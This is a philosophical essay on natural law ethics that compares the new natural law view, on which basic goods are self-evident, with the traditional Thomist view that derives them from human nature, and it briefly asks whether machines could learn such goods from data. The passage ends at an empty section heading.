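# Are basic human goods self-evident or derived from human nature, and can machines learn them from data?

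## Aquinas's text and the question it left open

Natural law ethics is the view that some things are good for human beings because of the kind of creatures they are, and that everyone can know at least the most basic of these goods by reason. Its best-known form is the one Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, set out in his *Summa Theologiae*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) treats his version as the central case and counts other theories as natural law theories to the extent that they share its main features.

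Aquinas puts goods before rules. Whether an action is right depends on how it responds to things worth pursuing, so his theory needs a list of those things and an account of how people know them. He mentions life, procreation, knowledge, society and reasonable conduct, and may not have meant the list to be complete. His followers agree about most of the items, but since 1965 they have disagreed sharply about how people know them. Some hold that people grasp that knowledge or friendship is good without inferring it from anything else, while others hold that this grasp depends on a prior understanding of human nature.

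### The basic terms

Speculative reason, also called theoretical reason, is reasoning about what is the case, while practical reason is reasoning about what is to be done. Someone working out why a fever rises is reasoning speculatively, but is reasoning practically when deciding whether to call a doctor. Germain Grisez, the American philosopher whose reading of Aquinas started the modern dispute, says that in theoretical knowledge the mind must conform to the facts. He contrasts this with practical knowledge, where the thing known does not yet exist and comes to exist only if someone acts on the thought.

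A basic good is something worth pursuing for its own sake. In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) identify such goods by asking "why?" until no further reason is needed. A man goes to the doctor to get better, and he wants to get better for the sake of health, which needs no further reason. Winning a contest is not a basic good, because people want to win for the sake of something else, such as using the prize or showing what they can do. They list seven categories of basic goods: life and health; knowledge and aesthetic experience; skilled work and play; harmony with other people; inner peace; consistency among one's judgments, choices and behavior; and harmony with God or some other more-than-human source of meaning. Later lists vary a little. Tollefsen, in *The New Natural Law Theory*, counts marriage as a separate good.

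For Aquinas, a natural inclination is a tendency that human beings have by nature, whether or not they feel it as a want. In the article after the one discussed here, in the question titled *The Natural Law*, he compares it to fire's tendency to give warmth, because each thing inclines to the activity that suits its form. He also recognizes that some people crave pleasures and others honors, but he holds that reason must direct all these cravings and does not turn every one into a precept.

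### The article step by step

Everyone in this dispute returns to question 94, article 2, of the first half of the *Summa*'s second part (cited as I-II), titled *Whether the natural law contains several precepts, or only one*. The article is part of a long treatment of law, in which Aquinas has already defined law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made by someone who has care of a community, and natural law as the way in which rational creatures share in God's plan for creation. Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, notes that Albert the Great had raised the question of how many precepts natural law contains but few others had, which is why the opening objections cite no authorities. Aquinas usually returned to the same subjects often, but McInerny (1980), in *The Principles of Natural Law*, points out that his other works contain no parallel to this discussion.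 Interpretation therefore depends heavily on the wording of a page or two of Latin.

Aquinas considers three arguments that natural law has only one precept. First, law is a kind of precept, so many precepts would make many laws. Second, human nature is one as a whole, and if its parts counted separately, even the inclinations of sensual appetite would belong to natural law. Third, reason, to which law belongs, is one. Aquinas replies that the precepts of natural law are to action what the first indemonstrable principles are to demonstration, and there are several such principles.

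His own answer begins from that analogy. Both sets of principles are self-evident (*per se nota*), meaning that a person who understands their terms knows them without needing a further premise to prove them. Some are evident to everyone, such as that a whole is greater than its part, but others are evident only to people who understand the terms. Anyone who understands that an angel has no body sees at once that an angel does not fill a place, but the uneducated do not. Aquinas's other example is "man is a rational being", which is self-evident in itself but not to someone who does not know what a man is.

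Aquinas then looks for what comes first in speculative and in practical reasoning. The first thing anyone grasps about anything is that it has being. The principle that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time rests on this, and all other speculative principles rest on that principle. Practical reason first grasps good, because every agent acts for an end and an end has the character of a good. The first precept of natural law comes from the notion that good is what all things seek: "good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided". The remaining precepts rest on this one, so whatever practical reason naturally apprehends as a human good belongs to natural law as something to be done or pursued.

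Aquinas writes that since good has the character of an end, reason naturally apprehends as good "all those things to which man has a natural inclination". The order of the precepts of natural law therefore matches the order of the inclinations, which he sorts into three ranks.

The lowest inclination, which human beings share with every substance, is to stay in existence. The precepts about preserving human life and warding off threats to it belong to this inclination. The next inclinations are shared with other animals, and Aquinas names the union of male and female and the raising of offspring. The highest are specific to human beings as rational, and include the inclinations to know the truth about God and to live in society. The matching precepts are to avoid ignorance and to avoid offending the people one has to live with.

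Aquinas also uses this to answer the objections. The many precepts make up one law because they all go back to the first precept. Even the inclinations of the appetites belong to that law, so far as reason rules them.

### Two passages that pull apart

Two claims in this answer are in tension. Aquinas opens by classing the precepts, in the plural, with self-evident principles, so other precepts besides the first need no proof. On this reading, a person who knows that knowledge is good did not have to infer it from a truth about human nature. Yet Aquinas later writes that "according to the order of natural inclinations, is the order of the precepts", and he explains this order by dividing human nature into layers. That division is speculative reasoning about what human beings are and what they have in common with stones and horses. If the precepts take their order from it, one could reasonably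 suppose that they take their justification from it too, and then a person would have to know something about what a human being is before knowing what is good for one.

The sentence that joins the two halves leaves the question open, because Aquinas says that reason "naturally" apprehends the objects of inclination as good but does not say what reason does with the inclination. Reason might observe the tendency and infer that its object is good, or, in a person who has the tendency, it might see the object as worth pursuing without any inference. McInerny remarks that "naturally", where Aquinas uses it a little earlier, can describe the way the mind apprehends the good, the immediacy of the judgment that the good should be pursued, or both. The word "self-evident" also leaves room for dispute. Aquinas's own example, that man is rational, is evident only to people who know what man is, and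 a defender of the second party can ask whether "knowledge is good for man" is any different.

The philosopher Mark Murphy named the two ways of reading Aquinas derivationism and inclinationism, and the names are still used. Derivationism is the view that people can derive the goods by studying human nature and its potentialities. Inclinationism is the view that people grasp the goods after experiencing inclinations, but do not infer the goods from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two views are compatible, since a person might come to know the same good in both ways.

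### The textbook reading and Grisez's attack on it

Grisez set out to overturn a reading that roughly resembles derivationism. In his summary of it, a man finds the command "Do good and avoid evil" in his conscience, as though God had written it there. To learn what is good and what is evil, he compares actions with his essence, and those that do not fit are bad. If he finds that stealing is bad, he has two premises, "Avoid evil" and "Stealing is evil", from which he deduces "Avoid stealing". All the particular rules of natural law are derived in the same way.

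Grisez did not attribute this view to any one author, though he cited Thomas Higgins's textbook *Man as Man* as a full presentation along these lines. He saw a similar view in the Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), who held that an act is good if it agrees with human nature and bad if it disagrees, and that the obligation to do or avoid it comes from God's will. McInerny called the summary a caricature but did not dispute that people believed it.

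Grisez's most direct objection is based on Aquinas's opening analogy between the precepts and the first principles of demonstration. If the precepts resemble those principles, all of them are starting points, so a reading that turns all but one into conclusions contradicts the analogy. The principle of noncontradiction plays the same role in speculative reasoning as the first precept does in practical reasoning. We can't think about geometry while ignoring it, but we don't deduce the axioms of geometry from it.

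Grisez also objects to how the textbook uses the word "good". Its command "Do good" leaves out "pursued", which reduces "good" to morally right conduct. For Aquinas, the word primarily means an end, such as life or knowledge. If someone saves a life by wrongful means, the act is bad but the life saved is still a good. The first precept therefore governs wrongdoers too. A thief also acts for the sake of something that looks good to him, and without that his behavior would not be intelligible as action. Grisez accordingly treats the precept as a source of action rather than a limit on it, as the textbook does. He adds a logical objection, that an act's agreement with human nature does not imply that anyone ought to do it.

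His replacement starts from experience. People have tendencies before they reason about them, and they learn by living what satisfies or frustrates those tendencies. For example, a teacher can bring a child to enjoy geometry only because the child is already curious. When people reflect on this experience speculatively, they only note that they have such tendencies. But when they ask what to do, practical reason applies the first precept, and the object of a tendency becomes an end to pursue. Reason thus forms the precept from the inclination without relying on a premise about human nature. Grisez and colleagues later described felt dispositions as the data for an insight into the good, so the insight is neither a deduction nor an intuition without any basis in experience.

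This is a strong case against the textbook, and even McInerny, Grisez's first major critic, agreed that the precepts are underived. Grisez says less about the three ranks. He calls Aquinas's paragraph about them very rich but leaves its details outside the scope of his paper. He makes only one observation: in each rank, Aquinas distinguishes an aspect of nature, the inclination based on it, and the precept that accords with it. The legal philosopher John Finnis, who built on Grisez's reading, was blunter. In a passage that McInerny quotes, he asks whether speculative considerations are intruding here and recommends that ethics set the threefold order aside as "an irrelevant schematization". That may be good advice for ethics, but it is a concession as an interpretation of Aquinas, because the line about the order of the precepts is in the text and has no role in Finnis's account.

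### The dispute since 1965

Grisez studied the article between 1960 and 1963 and drafted his commentary on sabbatical in the first three months of 1964, as he recalls in his annotated guide to the school's writings, *Explanations and Defenses of the Natural Law Theory*. *Natural Law Forum* published the commentary in 1965. According to the biographical note *About John Finnis*, he and Finnis first worked together in Rome in 1974, when a Capuchin friar recruited them to write the moral chapters of a Catholic catechism. Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* followed in 1980 and brought the theory many more readers among lawyers and philosophers.

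Ralph McInerny, a Thomist at the University of Notre Dame, responded in a lecture there in April 1980. He objected to the sharp line between fact and value, to the claim that the first principles are not yet moral, and to the denial of any ranking among the goods. In *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, Finnis and Grisez (1981) replied that McInerny had misunderstood their theories, had treated his own reading of Aquinas as known to be correct when judging theirs, and had mixed philosophical and historical criticism.

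The last of these charges points to a real difficulty in following the debate, because what Aquinas meant and what is true are separate questions, and a critic who proves Grisez wrong about the text has not yet refuted his theory. In 1987 Russell Hittinger published *A Critique of the New Natural Law Theory*, and "new natural law theory", a label critics seem to have used first, became the usual name. In the same year Grisez, Finnis and their collaborator Joseph Boyle restated the theory as philosophy and warned that it differs in various ways from what Aquinas taught. By 2010 Grisez still thought his 1965 article was sound, except for some statements in its last part on matters where he had come to believe that Aquinas was mistaken.

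Grant sorts the participants into two camps in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and Natural Law Methodology*. Finnis, Grisez and Robert George deny that a philosophy of human nature must come before natural law ethics. Hittinger, McInerny, Henry Veatch and Anthony Lisska, usually called traditional Thomists, insist that natural law ethics depends on such a philosophy, though they differ on how.

More recent defenders of derivation have had to explain how everyone can know the first precepts, as Aquinas thinks they do, when very few people could follow a metaphysical argument for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Jensen (2015) and Stephen Brock (2020) both offer accounts meant to resolve this difficulty. The meaning of Aquinas's text is also still disputed. *The So-Called "New Natural Law Theory"*, an essay from The Josias that also appeared in Spanish in 2024, argues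 that Grisez exaggerates the distance between speculative and practical reason.

These authors all write about human knowers, who have the relevant inclinations and can reflect on them from the inside. A machine that has only records of what people do and say seems confined to what Grisez describes as the purely theoretical view, from which one observes that people have tendencies and satisfy them more or less well. If the traditional Thomists are right, such observations might lead to knowledge of human goods when combined with a sound account of human nature. On Grisez's view, the machine would also need an act of practical understanding, and it is not obvious that any quantity of records could supply one.

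## What it means to call a good self-evident

Grisez and Finnis call the basic goods self-evident in Aquinas's sense, meaning that people can know them without proof. In everyday English the word suggests something nobody could miss or doubt, and several objections to their theory depend on which sense the critic has in mind.

### Truths without a middle term

A proof usually connects the subject of its conclusion to the predicate through a third concept, called the middle term. For example, whales suckle their young because whales are mammals and mammals suckle their young. The middle term here is "mammal". A self-evident proposition has no middle term, so no proof will help someone who fails to see that it is true. That person needs a better grasp of its terms.

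Grisez explains Aquinas's distinction between what is self-evident in itself and what is self-evident to us. A proposition is self-evident in itself if nothing more basic explains its truth. It becomes self-evident to a person when they understand it well enough to recognize this and so stop looking for a derivation. Grisez requires both conditions because proof cannot stop at a principle that people still expect to see proved.

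Grisez's example of a self-evident truth is "Rust is an oxide". Being an oxide belongs to what he calls the intelligibility of rust, which is everything the word would mean to someone who knew rust fully in the relevant respect. The fact that there is rust on the left rear fender of his car is not part of that intelligibility. A child who knows that rust forms on metal already knows one self-evident truth about it, even without having heard of oxides. Self-evident truths differ from tautologies because nobody can find out that rust is an oxide by inspecting the meaning of the word, since both terms come from experience. By contrast, if "stealing" just means taking property unjustly, "stealing is wrong" follows from the definition and doesn't help someone decide whether a particular taking is unjust.

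The rust example helps Grisez less than it seems to. Chemists needed experiments and much inference to find out what rust is, and only then could anyone say that being an oxide is part of what it is. A proposition can therefore be self-evident in itself for centuries before it is self-evident to anybody. If "knowledge is good for human beings" were like that, people would first need an account of what human beings are, which is roughly what the traditional Thomists maintain. Grisez avoids this result by holding that the precepts Aquinas mentions in the article are self-evident to everyone. He thinks only certain others, such as that God should be loved above all, are self-evident to some people and not to others. Finnis is more cautious in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*. He notes that Aquinas never says which of the precepts, if any, only the wise can see, and suggests that the goodness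 of knowing about God may be one of them.

### Obviousness, certainty and intuition

Finnis calls the good of knowledge obvious, meaning obvious to someone with the relevant experience. Such a person has felt the urge to ask questions, has seen how answers relate to questions, and knows that there are further questions and other people who would be glad to have the answers. A newborn has presumably had none of these experiences, so the principle that knowledge is worth having is not innate. The principle can be self-evident even if some people never grasp it, as long as those who do understand it need no argument for it.

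He also complains that philosophers commonly mistake self-evidence for a feeling of certainty. In his view a feeling can't validate a principle, because people need principles to decide which feelings of certainty to trust. He compares the practical principles with the norms of empirical inquiry, such as preferring simple theories that predict successfully. Scientists rely on these norms in any demonstration, so they can't demonstrate the norms themselves. Most scientists never put them into words. Someone could deny them without talking nonsense, but would no longer be a serious inquirer.

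Grisez and colleagues also deny that the principles are intuitions, by which they mean insights unrelated to any data. They must therefore explain how people come to recognize a good from felt dispositions, which are the data.

### From an inclination to a general good

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis denies that people derive the basic goods. On his reading of Aquinas, the goods are "not inferred or derived from anything", whether facts, metaphysical claims about human nature, the function of a human being, or the idea that nature has purposes.

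His own account starts with ordinary curiosity. Suppose a man wonders what happened on the night of a murder. At first he wants only the answer. Then, almost without noticing, he comes to see that finding out is worthwhile in general, for questions he has not yet asked and for other people as well as himself. In a single act of understanding, he sees the answer he wants as one instance of a general form of good. He doesn't infer that knowledge is good from the fact that he is inclined to seek it.

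When Finnis calls knowledge a good, he means that "I wanted to find out" makes sense of what someone is doing, even if the person should have been doing something else. He thinks some truths are more worth knowing than others. For example, whether the arguments in his book are sound matters more than how many milligrams of ink are in a copy. On his view, knowledge need not be the highest good, and nobody has a duty to pursue it at every moment.

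Facts still play a part in recognizing a self-evident good. Someone who believed that no question could be answered would not see knowledge as a good to pursue, so anyone who does see it that way must know that some questions have answers. Finnis treats this as a condition for understanding the good and denies that it is a premise, since the possibility of getting answers doesn't show that they are worth having. He similarly argues that we can't infer that knowledge is good from the fact that Socrates valued it and flourished, because we already assume that what Socrates had was worth having when we judge that he flourished.

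The 1987 paper describes the experience behind these insights in more detail. People have dispositions toward what will fulfill them. Some belong to the body and its various powers, and others are emotional responses. These dispositions can move people before they think about goods. A three-year-old who cleverly raids the cookie jar finds a means to an end, but only a feeling sets the end. People become aware of their dispositions through such behavior, and only then can the dispositions serve as data.

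This account most directly fits the three goods that Grisez and his co-authors call substantive: life and health, knowledge and aesthetic experience, and skilled work and play. People share in these before they choose anything, since a baby is alive without having decided to be. The other four goods on their list, all kinds of harmony, are reflexive, meaning that they consist partly of choices.

Reflexive goods raise a problem of circularity. If friendship consists partly in choosing friendship, a person can't learn that it is good by reflecting on that choice, because he must already have seen it as good to make it. Grisez and colleagues reply that the data come from choices about substantive goods. Suppose two people want the same workshop on the same evening. They get in each other's way, neither finishes anything, and each can see from the frustration that getting along would be good.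 The account isn't circular because they learn this from choices about carpentry.

Theory can also deepen people's understanding of a good, though their initial grasp of it doesn't come from theory. People have learned from medicine what health involves, and a scientist appreciates knowledge in ways that she could not as a curious child, though she still acts on the same principle.

The distinction between data and premises affects what can undermine a belief. When someone infers a conclusion from a premise, discrediting the premise removes his support for the conclusion. But Finnis considers the hypothesis that curiosity is at bottom a form of sexuality, and says its truth would have no bearing on whether knowledge is worth having. Curiosity gives people the occasion to see that knowledge is good, but they don't use it as evidence. Similarly, a child learns that a whole is greater than its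 part by handling apples and bricks, but doesn't hold it as a generalization about apples and bricks. This protects the insight from psychological debunking, but also makes it harder to defend. If facts about an inclination can't count against an insight, they can't do much to confirm it either, so someone who claims to see a good that others miss has little evidence to offer them.

### Asking why

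Grisez and colleagues find the basic goods by asking why a person does something, then asking "why?" of each answer until no further reason is needed.

Suppose a woman spends her Saturday mending her neighbor's fence. Asked why, she says that the wind blew it down and he can't fix it himself. Asked why that matters to her, she says that she wants to help him and, if pressed further, that she wants them to be good neighbors. Asked why she wants that, she has nothing to add, and the question begins to sound odd. Her purpose is a state of affairs, an upright fence, which she will achieve by evening. The good she is acting for is neighborliness, which the mended fence realizes in one small way and which will still give her reasons to do other things next year.

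She could have had other reasons. If she takes pride in good carpentry, the questions end at skilled work. If she is hoping to borrow his ladder, she wants it to fix her leaking roof, and she wants the roof fixed to protect her health, so the questions end there. An observer who saw only the fence and the hammer could not tell which of these reasons was hers, and she might have more than one.

A chain of reasons has to end somewhere, because people do finish deliberating and act, which they could not do if every reason needed a further one. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that every chain ends in one of the same seven goods. A stamp collector might treat owning the complete set as reason enough.

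Grisez and colleagues argue case by case against other places where a chain of reasons might end. Wealth and the freedom to do as one pleases are useful for getting other things. Enjoyment is only part of a good. Dignity and self-respect combine several goods, and people can promote them only through those goods. If a woman's dignity suffers because she has no job to support her family, the way to restore it is to help her find suitable work. Perfect happiness would be a state of affairs in which someone had no further reason to act except to maintain it, so it is a purpose and not a reason. Most of this is plausible, but it concerns how goods relate to one another, and the woman at the fence could answer every question put to her without having a view on any of these arguments.

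### Does denying the good of knowledge defeat itself?

Grisez and colleagues call such arguments dialectical defense. Nobody can prove a first principle from prior premises, but one can show the problems that follow from denying it. They say, for instance, that anyone who treats life as merely useful ends up with an untenable split between the person and the body.

Finnis's defense of knowledge is the most developed example. It relies on the fact that some statements undermine themselves when someone asserts them. "I am not singing" is false if the speaker sings it, though she could truthfully write it down. "I do not exist" is false however anyone asserts it. Finnis puts "knowledge is not a good" in the same class as "I do not exist", and his argument runs as follows:

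1. A skeptic asserts, as a serious contribution to rational discussion, that truth is not a good worth pursuing or knowing.
2. Anyone who asserts something in that spirit takes on a commitment to believing that the assertion is worth making, and worth making because it is true.
3. The skeptic therefore has a commitment to believing that truth is a good worth pursuing or knowing.
4. This contradicts what he asserted.
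5. People should abandon positions that defeat themselves, so he should abandon his denial.

Finnis says that this argument shows only that the arguments against the value of knowledge fail, not that its value is self-evident or objective. He also says that it works for knowledge alone among the basic goods, and that a skeptic can stay consistent by asserting nothing. Yet by the end of the section he concludes that the principle has as good a claim to be objective as any other proposition whose denial becomes false whenever someone asserts it. His premises don't support that. "I do not exist" is false whenever someone says it, because the speaker exists. But someone who asserts that truth is not worth knowing shows at most that he believes it is, and that belief could be wrong. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is just as hard to assert sincerely, but it can be true of someone who hasn't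 noticed the rain.

The move from the second step to the third is also doubtful. A skeptic might think that scholars are wasting their lives and want them to know it so that they will stop. He values one particular truth as a means to something else, which doesn't commit him to valuing truth in general or for its own sake. Grisez and colleagues maintain that the argument works against this skeptic too, because anyone who argues that truth is merely instrumental presupposes that knowing theoretical truth is basically good, but it is hard to see why he must presuppose this. Finnis could answer that the second step doesn't apply to this skeptic, because he doesn't make his assertion simply because it is true. In that case the argument applies only to people who already pursue truth for its own sake.

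Finnis's argument establishes only what people value while they are arguing. It does not establish that truth is good for a farmer who has never joined such a discussion, or for the skeptic once he stops arguing. The new natural law theorists argue separately that the goods are good for everyone. According to Grisez and colleagues, goods as reason understands them "have no proper names attached to them", so a person who sees why health is worth having sees that it is worth having for anybody. That may be right, but it describes what someone with the insight sees, and a person who denies having the insight won't gain it by being shown that he is inconsistent. Finnis's argument does give inquirers a reason not to argue themselves out of caring about truth.

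### Why the lists differ

If people know the basic goods by understanding the terms, those who have thought hardest about them should produce the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several lists, including those of Grisez (1983), Finnis (1980), Murphy (2001) and two others in the tradition, Chappell (1995) and Jonathan Crowe (2019). Similar entries from these five lists appear side by side below, though some of the matches are loose.

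| | Grisez | Finnis | Chappell | Murphy | Crowe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health | life and health | life | physical and mental health and harmony | life | life; health |
| Knowledge | knowledge of truth | knowledge | truth and the knowledge of it | knowledge | understanding |
| Beauty | appreciation of beauty | aesthetic appreciation | aesthetic value | aesthetic experience | appreciation |
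| Other people | justice and friendship | friendship | friendship; people; fairness | friendship and community | friendship |
| Work and play | playful activities | play | achievements | excellence in work and play | play |
| Reason in action | practical reasonableness | practical reasonableness | reason, rationality and reasonableness | excellence in agency | reasonableness |
| Inner harmony | self-integration; authenticity | – | – | inner peace | – |
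| Religion | religion | religion | – | religion | – |
| Pleasure | – | – | pleasure and the avoidance of pain | – | pleasure |
| Other | – | – | the natural world | happiness | meaning |

The lists agree fairly well on the first six rows and differ mostly in the last four. Authors have also revised their own lists. In 1987 Grisez and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier lists had differed somewhat and said that seven categories now seemed adequate. Finnis repeated the seven in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (1990) and had added marriage by 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions critics who would remove items: Echeñique denies that life is a basic good in the way these theorists suppose, Cuneo rejects religion as a basic good, and Macedo has argued against including marriage.

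Pleasure is probably the most awkward case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common sense initially supports Chappell's inclusion of pleasure as a basic good, since nearly everyone would say that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are basic reasons for action. The encyclopedia says that only Chappell's list includes pleasure, but by its own account Crowe's does too. Everyone agrees that a person who avoids touching a hot stove partly because it would hurt has some reason to avoid it. Grisez and colleagues reply that pleasure and pain move people without being reasons in their sense. They add that pain is naturally beneficial, since people who never felt it could hardly look after their health. When pain does bear on a reason, they think it is usually because it disturbs inner peace. Other writers follow Aristotle and hold that pleasure is not a good apart from the activity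 in which someone takes it.

One reply to the whole objection is that disagreement proves nothing. Finnis, arguing about whether legal questions have uniquely right answers, writes that disagreement is "a mere fact about people" and logically irrelevant to the merits of any practical claim. He is right about truth, since people can disagree about something that is true. But the new natural law theorists also claim that understanding the terms of a self-evident proposition is enough to know that it is true. When a specialist who plainly understands "pleasure" and "good" does not agree, that is some evidence that understanding the terms isn't enough in this case.

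The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the better reply that people's knowledge of the goods is mostly implicit in what they pursue, and a list is an attempt to put that knowledge into words in an illuminating way. Two people might share the knowledge and describe it differently.

This makes the variety of lists much less damaging, but it also narrows what the theorists can call self-evident. "Friendship is good" may well need no proof. "Friendship is a basic good" adds that its goodness doesn't come from some other good, and calling a list complete adds that there are no other basic goods. Most disputes are about these added claims, such as whether marriage is more than friendship and procreation together, whether religion is a kind of friendship, or whether avoiding pain is just a way of keeping inner peace. These disputes are about whether one good derives from another. By Grisez's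 1965 definition, a principle is self-evident to people only when they recognize that it can't be derived. The contested items are therefore not yet self-evident even to the experts, and their defenders have to argue for them, as they already do.

### Lee's dilemma

Lee (2020) argues in *The Conceptions of Self-Evidence in the Finnis Reconstruction of Natural Law* that Finnis switches between two incompatible notions of self-evidence. On Aquinas's notion, a self-evident proposition reports how real things are related. Lee finds the other notion in modern symbolic logic and associates it with David Hilbert, the mathematician who rebuilt geometry on new axioms in 1899. Those axioms fix how terms such as "point" and "between" relate to one another, without describing any actual points.

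According to Lee, neither notion of self-evidence supports Finnis's position. On Aquinas's notion, "knowledge is good for human beings" is a factual claim about knowledge and human dispositions, and Finnis accepts that one cannot derive values from facts. On the formal notion, the same sentence means only that knowledge belongs to the set of desirable dispositions. This is a relation between symbols and gives nobody a reason to act.

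The charge that Finnis switches notions is weak. He mentions Hilbert only in passing, and he says that modern geometers choose axioms for the systems those axioms generate, not for their self-evidence. He finds appeals to self-evidence only at a few points, such as in how geometers understand "between", and he leaves open whether pure geometry states truths at all. His comparison depends on the norms of empirical inquiry, which he discusses next.

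Lee's argument about Aquinas's notion deserves more attention, because it is fair to ask why a practical truth about real human beings and what fulfills them isn't one more fact about them. Grisez and colleagues answer by contrasting theoretical and practical knowledge. They hold that a practical truth concerns what "is to be", and they deny that anyone reaches it by first establishing what is. Lee restates Finnis's view as the claim that knowledge is self-evidently useful to human beings "given the data on human nature". The word "given" makes the data a premise, which Finnis denies they are.

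Lee ends with the American Declaration of Independence, whose signers called it self-evident that all men are created equal. He quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who doubts that people who flout human rights fail to understand the concept "men". The parallel with the basic goods is imperfect, because equality is a moral claim and Finnis says that these goods come before morality. A slaveholder could see that life and knowledge are good and still deny them to other people. But Shapiro's doubt raises the question of how much a person must understand before it is evident to them that knowledge is good. Finnis requires some experience of curiosity and of questions that have answers. The traditional Thomists think that it also takes at least a rough grasp of what a human being is.

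## How goods are drawn from an account of human nature

Traditional Thomists derive human goods from human nature because they define a good as whatever completes or perfects a thing of a given kind. Different things complete oaks, dogs and human beings, so someone who knew nothing about oaks could not say what is good for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Aquinas and most of his successors, and contrasts it with two others. Thomas Hobbes held that things are good because people desire them, and he built his natural law on the desire to avoid violent death, which he thought all healthy human beings share. Platonists hold that knowledge or beauty is good in itself, and that human nature only limits how much of it people can achieve.

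Grisez and Finnis also say that the basic goods fulfill people, so the definition alone does not settle the dispute.

### Good as completion

The philosopher Steven Jensen explains the older definition in his lecture *Why G.E. Moore Could Have Used a Few Lessons in Thomistic Psychology* (2023). He says that "good" is a relational term, like "opening" in chess. A move is an opening because it comes before the others, not because opening moves share some special quality. Similarly, sharpness is good in a knife because of what knives do, and a doctor's knowledge is good because it helps the doctor heal.

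Jensen concludes that the good is the completion of something that is moving toward an endpoint. Completeness alone does not make a thing good. A triangle is complete once it has three sides, but nobody calls triangles good or bad, because a triangle has no function. A knife is incomplete without a handle because it needs one to cut properly, but it does not lack ink, which it has no use for.

Aquinas calls such a movement an "inclination", a word he uses very broadly. An arrow's inclination toward its target comes from the archer, while a tree's inclination to put out roots comes from the tree itself. Jensen thinks many modern philosophers no longer believe in inclinations of this second sort. His main example is G. E. Moore, the English philosopher who argued in 1903 that goodness is a property outside nature. If nothing in nature has an inclination of its own, there are no completions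 to find, and goodness has to be some peculiar extra property. Jensen therefore thinks Moore reasoned well from a mistaken picture of nature.

### Essence, average and biology

By a thing's nature, traditional Thomists mean its essence, which makes it the kind of thing it is, together with the direction of activity that comes with that essence. Oderberg (2010), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, gives examples of essences: gold is the metal with atomic number 79, a fish is a water-dwelling vertebrate that has gills when mature, and a human being is a rational animal. He thinks such definitions are true of the things themselves and not just of our words, though they rarely capture everything about them.

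A thing's function, in Oderberg's broadest sense, is the activity natural to it. Even condensation has a function, because it plays a part in the water cycle. But only living things can flourish or come to harm, because only they act in ways whose effects remain within them, as a plant does when it feeds itself.

In this sense, a thing's nature determines how it develops when nothing prevents it, not what usually happens to it. Most acorns rot or get eaten, but it is still an acorn's nature to grow into an oak. Tooth decay is extremely common in humans but does nothing to fulfil their nature. The French Thomist Jacques Maritain, whom Oderberg quotes, wrote of a "normality of functioning" that depends on a thing's essence. He compared it to the equation that a curve follows, except that people have to follow theirs freely. A survey of what most people do could not establish what is normal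 in Maritain's sense.

Human nature is also more than biology, because reason belongs to the essence. Oderberg wants natural law theorists to follow the work of biologists and psychologists, but he rejects any "Darwinian natural law". Critics often object that nobody designed human beings for anything. He replies that people can recognize a function without asking where it came from. That seems right about hearts, since everyone agrees that they pump blood. But when an evolutionary biologist says that this is the heart's function, they may mean only that hearts exist because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Something that helped our ancestors reproduce need not complete anyone now, so the traditional Thomists need more than the biologist's notion of function.

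### A derivation for knowledge

Jensen's favorite case is knowledge. Laid out as an argument, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings have an intellect, a power that by its nature moves toward grasping the truth.
2. A movement toward an end is complete when it reaches that end, so understanding the truth completes the intellect.
3. The good of anything that moves toward an end is the completion of that movement.
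4. Understanding the truth is therefore the good of the intellect.
5. Whatever completes a human power is, to that extent, good for the human being who has it.
6. Knowledge of the truth is therefore a human good.

Jensen bases the claim about the intellect on ordinary observation. He compares understanding to digestion. People choose to eat but don't choose to digest, and the mind likewise starts trying to understand whatever comes before it without any decision to do so. People also want to know things, but he treats this as a separate inclination, which belongs to the will.

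Jensen insists on the separation because he thinks we consciously desire only what we already see as good, so conscious desires can't reveal a good to us. Anna wants pizza only because she already sees it as good in some way. If she could discover the good of knowledge only by noticing that she wanted it, she would have had to see the good before she discovered it. Grisez and his co-authors would not accept this about every desire, since in their example a three-year-old at the cookie jar acts on a feeling before grasping any good. Jensen's argument therefore works only if even feelings follow some perception of their object as good.

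Nobody can believe something while thinking it false. This supports Jensen's claim that the intellect moves toward truth, and supports it better than the comparison with digestion does. People's many comforting false beliefs might also seem to count against the claim, but even these have to look true to the people who hold them.

The bridge principle, that the good is the completion of a movement toward an end, is supported with the examples of pens, knives and eyes. Charlton (2016), reviewing Jensen's book *Knowing the Natural Law*, objects that Jensen uses "completion" for both the attributes that enable a thing to function well, such as a knife's sharp edge, and the end for which it exists, such as cutting. Charlton also asks whether we infer that something is good from the fact that we aim at it, or whether aiming at it is the same as thinking it good.

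The ambiguity is probably harmless here, because the argument about knowledge only needs "completion" to mean reaching an end. A bigger problem is that the principle covers too much. Jensen allows that hitting the target is the good of an arrow, but this gives nobody a reason to want the arrow to hit. Diem (2021), in *On Value and Obligation in Practical Reason*, similarly argues that a person can know it is good for a spider to eat a fly without caring whether it does. Diem, himself a Thomist, thinks the same is true of a person's own nature, because observing that one has an inclination is different from feeling a desire. The six steps might therefore show that knowledge completes human beings without giving anyone a motive to pursue it. Whether such facts can support an "ought" is a further question, associated with David Hume.

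The step from the good of a power to the good of a person also needs support. Jensen cites Aquinas's remark that a person wills what suits each power as well as what suits the whole human being. This is easy to accept for knowledge, since understanding is something a person does and not something that happens in one of the person's parts, but it is harder to accept for reproduction. A review of *Knowing the Natural Law* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Jensen finds the end of human sexuality almost by examining the sex organs. The review cites the English Dominican Columba Ryan, who answered such arguments nearly half a century earlier by saying that a person is not simply a complex of organs.

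### How much each Thomist derives

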